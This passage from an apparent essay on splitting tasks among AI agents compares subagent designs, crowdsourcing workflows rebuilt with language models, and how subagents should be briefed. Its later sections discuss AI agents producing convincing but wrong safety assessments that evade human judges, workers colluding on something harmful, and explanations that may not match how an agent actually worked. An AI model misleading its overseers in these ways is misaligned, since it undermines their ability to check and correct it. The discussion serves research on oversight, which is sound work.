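Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, look for places in a task where little has to be handed over. They draw each step as a point and connect two points if the later step needs something from the earlier one. Some connections are bridges, meaning that removing one would split the drawing in two. A subagent (an agent that another agent delegates work to) can take the steps on one side of a bridge and needs only one result from the other side.

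They compared one agent with three existing team designs, and with a system of their own that tries to delegate only at bridges. With GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from July 2026, the scores were:

| Task | One agent | Three existing team designs | Delegating at bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a whole code project | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
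| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

The results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro were similar, except that one of the existing designs scored slightly lower than a single agent on everyday tasks, and delegating at bridges scored slightly higher than a single agent on the code project (49.2 against 48.7). The coding tasks had fewer bridges, which would explain why all three existing designs did worse than a single agent on them with both models. This fits the engineer's complaint that a fault in a laser may need a change to an algorithm.

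The results are less encouraging for deep trees of questions like Ought's. When Yuan and colleagues let DeepSeek-V4-Pro subagents create subagents of their own, the score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.4, and one more level reduced it to 63.2. Using more than four agents didn't help either. The everyday tasks had about three bridges each, so a fifth or sixth agent usually had no natural piece of work. A problem with more bridges might support a larger tree.

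But somebody has to find the bridges before the work is done, and people still seem to be better at this. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), GPT-5 scored 57.0% on a demanding test with self-consistency. Systems that organised teams automatically rarely beat that score, and the few clear improvements were four to seven points, at about two to five times the cost. A team designed by an expert scored 96.5% for about the same cost as self-consistency.

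*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to split problems for models, describes a similar trade-off. Plans made by people are steady and can include checks for known weaknesses, but they don't adapt to unusual cases. Models can make a new plan for each question, but they may leave out a necessary step or add a useless one. Turkomatic's crowd workers had similar trouble, and there too an outsider who understood the goal could improve the plan.

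### What a subagent needs to know

Companies that build AI agents have run into the same problems as people who brief crowd workers. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic describes a lead agent that at first gave its subagents short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs a goal, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

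Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, went further in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). In its example, subagents are building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and another builds a bird that doesn't match it. Each makes a reasonable choice about something the instructions left open. Cognition therefore recommends that agents share the full record of what they have done as well as their messages.

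Giving each worker a full record of the work brings back the long context that splitting the task was supposed to avoid. Yuan and colleagues instead let subagents look up each other's results when they need them. Without these lookups, their system's score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.2. This is similar to WearWrite, where workers had a small job but could consult the rest of the document at any time.

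### Crowd workflows rebuilt with models

Researchers have also replaced the workers with models in procedures designed for crowds. Tongshuang Wu and colleagues (2023) had students rebuild six of these procedures this way as coursework. According to *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025), the results varied widely with task complexity.

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* describes rebuilding three more crowdsourcing workflows with language models: Soylent's text shortening, the story-writing procedure from *Mechanical Novel*, and Cascade, which sorts items into categories. Human raters preferred the stories written in stages to stories a model wrote from a single request. People could also control the contents of the staged stories more precisely.

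The procedures used with crowds had to be adapted for models. Ten people will suggest different ways to continue a story because they are different people, but ten answers from one model can be much alike, so the story procedure needed extra instructions to produce variety. Models also had mixed success at checking their own work and often agreed with what they had already written, even when it was wrong. In Soylent, by contrast, workers couldn't vote on a paragraph they had helped to edit.

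The same work recommends giving a model only as much context as it needs, since too much instruction can confuse models as well as people. It lists WearWrite as an example of a user guiding a task while it is under way, and notes that crowd systems used such guidance in more varied ways than the model-based systems of the time (2023 or earlier).

### Research that is hard to judge

The tasks so far had right answers, or at least results that people could score. Safety researchers would like AI agents to help work out whether the next, more capable AI model is safe to use, and the results of that task are much harder to score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken answer even if none of them meant to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to human judges,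 so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that people miss.

Bowkis and colleagues think it's unclear, for two reasons, whether splitting the assessment into questions that people can judge would work.

Some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgment. Suppose an experiment finds that a test exposes a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how far the result applies to a new model that nobody trained that way. Experts may disagree, and the question can't be split further into facts that a person could look up. Splitting would still help if each piece were easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often that is true.

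The other problem is combining the answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten experiments each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 in a million. But if they all rely on the same assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and they all fail when it is, the chance that they all miss the model is at least 10%, more than 15,000 times higher. Someone who checked each experiment separately could approve all ten without noticing the shared assumption.

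Here every result can be correct, yet people can misjudge how much confidence the results together justify. This differs from an obfuscated argument, in which some step is false but nobody can find it. The problem here resembles the Hanoi step on which most copies give the same wrong answer, except that the puzzle had a known solution to compare with.

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing possible methods on questions that specialists can judge but non-specialists can't. Researchers could then measure whether splitting the work brings non-specialists closer to the specialists' answers. They also suggest condensing the research instead of dividing it. An agent would produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of work, and human reviewers would read those studies in full.

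### Splitting for ability or for checking?

Whether strong models still need their work split depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues found in their tests that strong models don't need this for most coding. A good split still improves the result for research that draws on many sources and for jobs with hundreds of dependent steps.

Stronger models can benefit from structure too. The expert's team design in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* added 39.5 points to GPT-5's score but only 10 to that of GPT-OSS, a less capable model. GPT-4o, an older model, kept making mistakes in calculation and in finding information, and did no better however the work was organised. This suggests that structure can't make up for every weakness in the workers. A worker has to be able to do the smallest pieces, and a capable one may gain more from a good plan.

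People will still need smaller pieces as models improve, because a person can read only so many pages in an hour. Meyerson and colleagues expect tiny steps to make AI systems easier to audit and control, since each worker sees little and has few chances to cooperate with others on something harmful. That seems right for the individual steps. But no person could read a million moves, and checking a few hundred at random would probably miss a single mistake. An auditor would do better to examine the strategy, which fits on a page, and let a program check that each move follows it. But open-ended work rarely has a rule that a program can apply.

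The pieces that are easiest for a human to check may also be the wrong ones for doing the work well. On the command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 77.1 alone, 75.1 when it delegated at bridges and 73.1 with the best of the existing team designs. Developers who required separate pieces for people to inspect would have lost two to four points. They could instead let one agent do the whole job and then ask it to explain the result in small steps, but the explanation might not match how the agent did the work. Radhakrishnan and colleagues split questions to reduce that problem.
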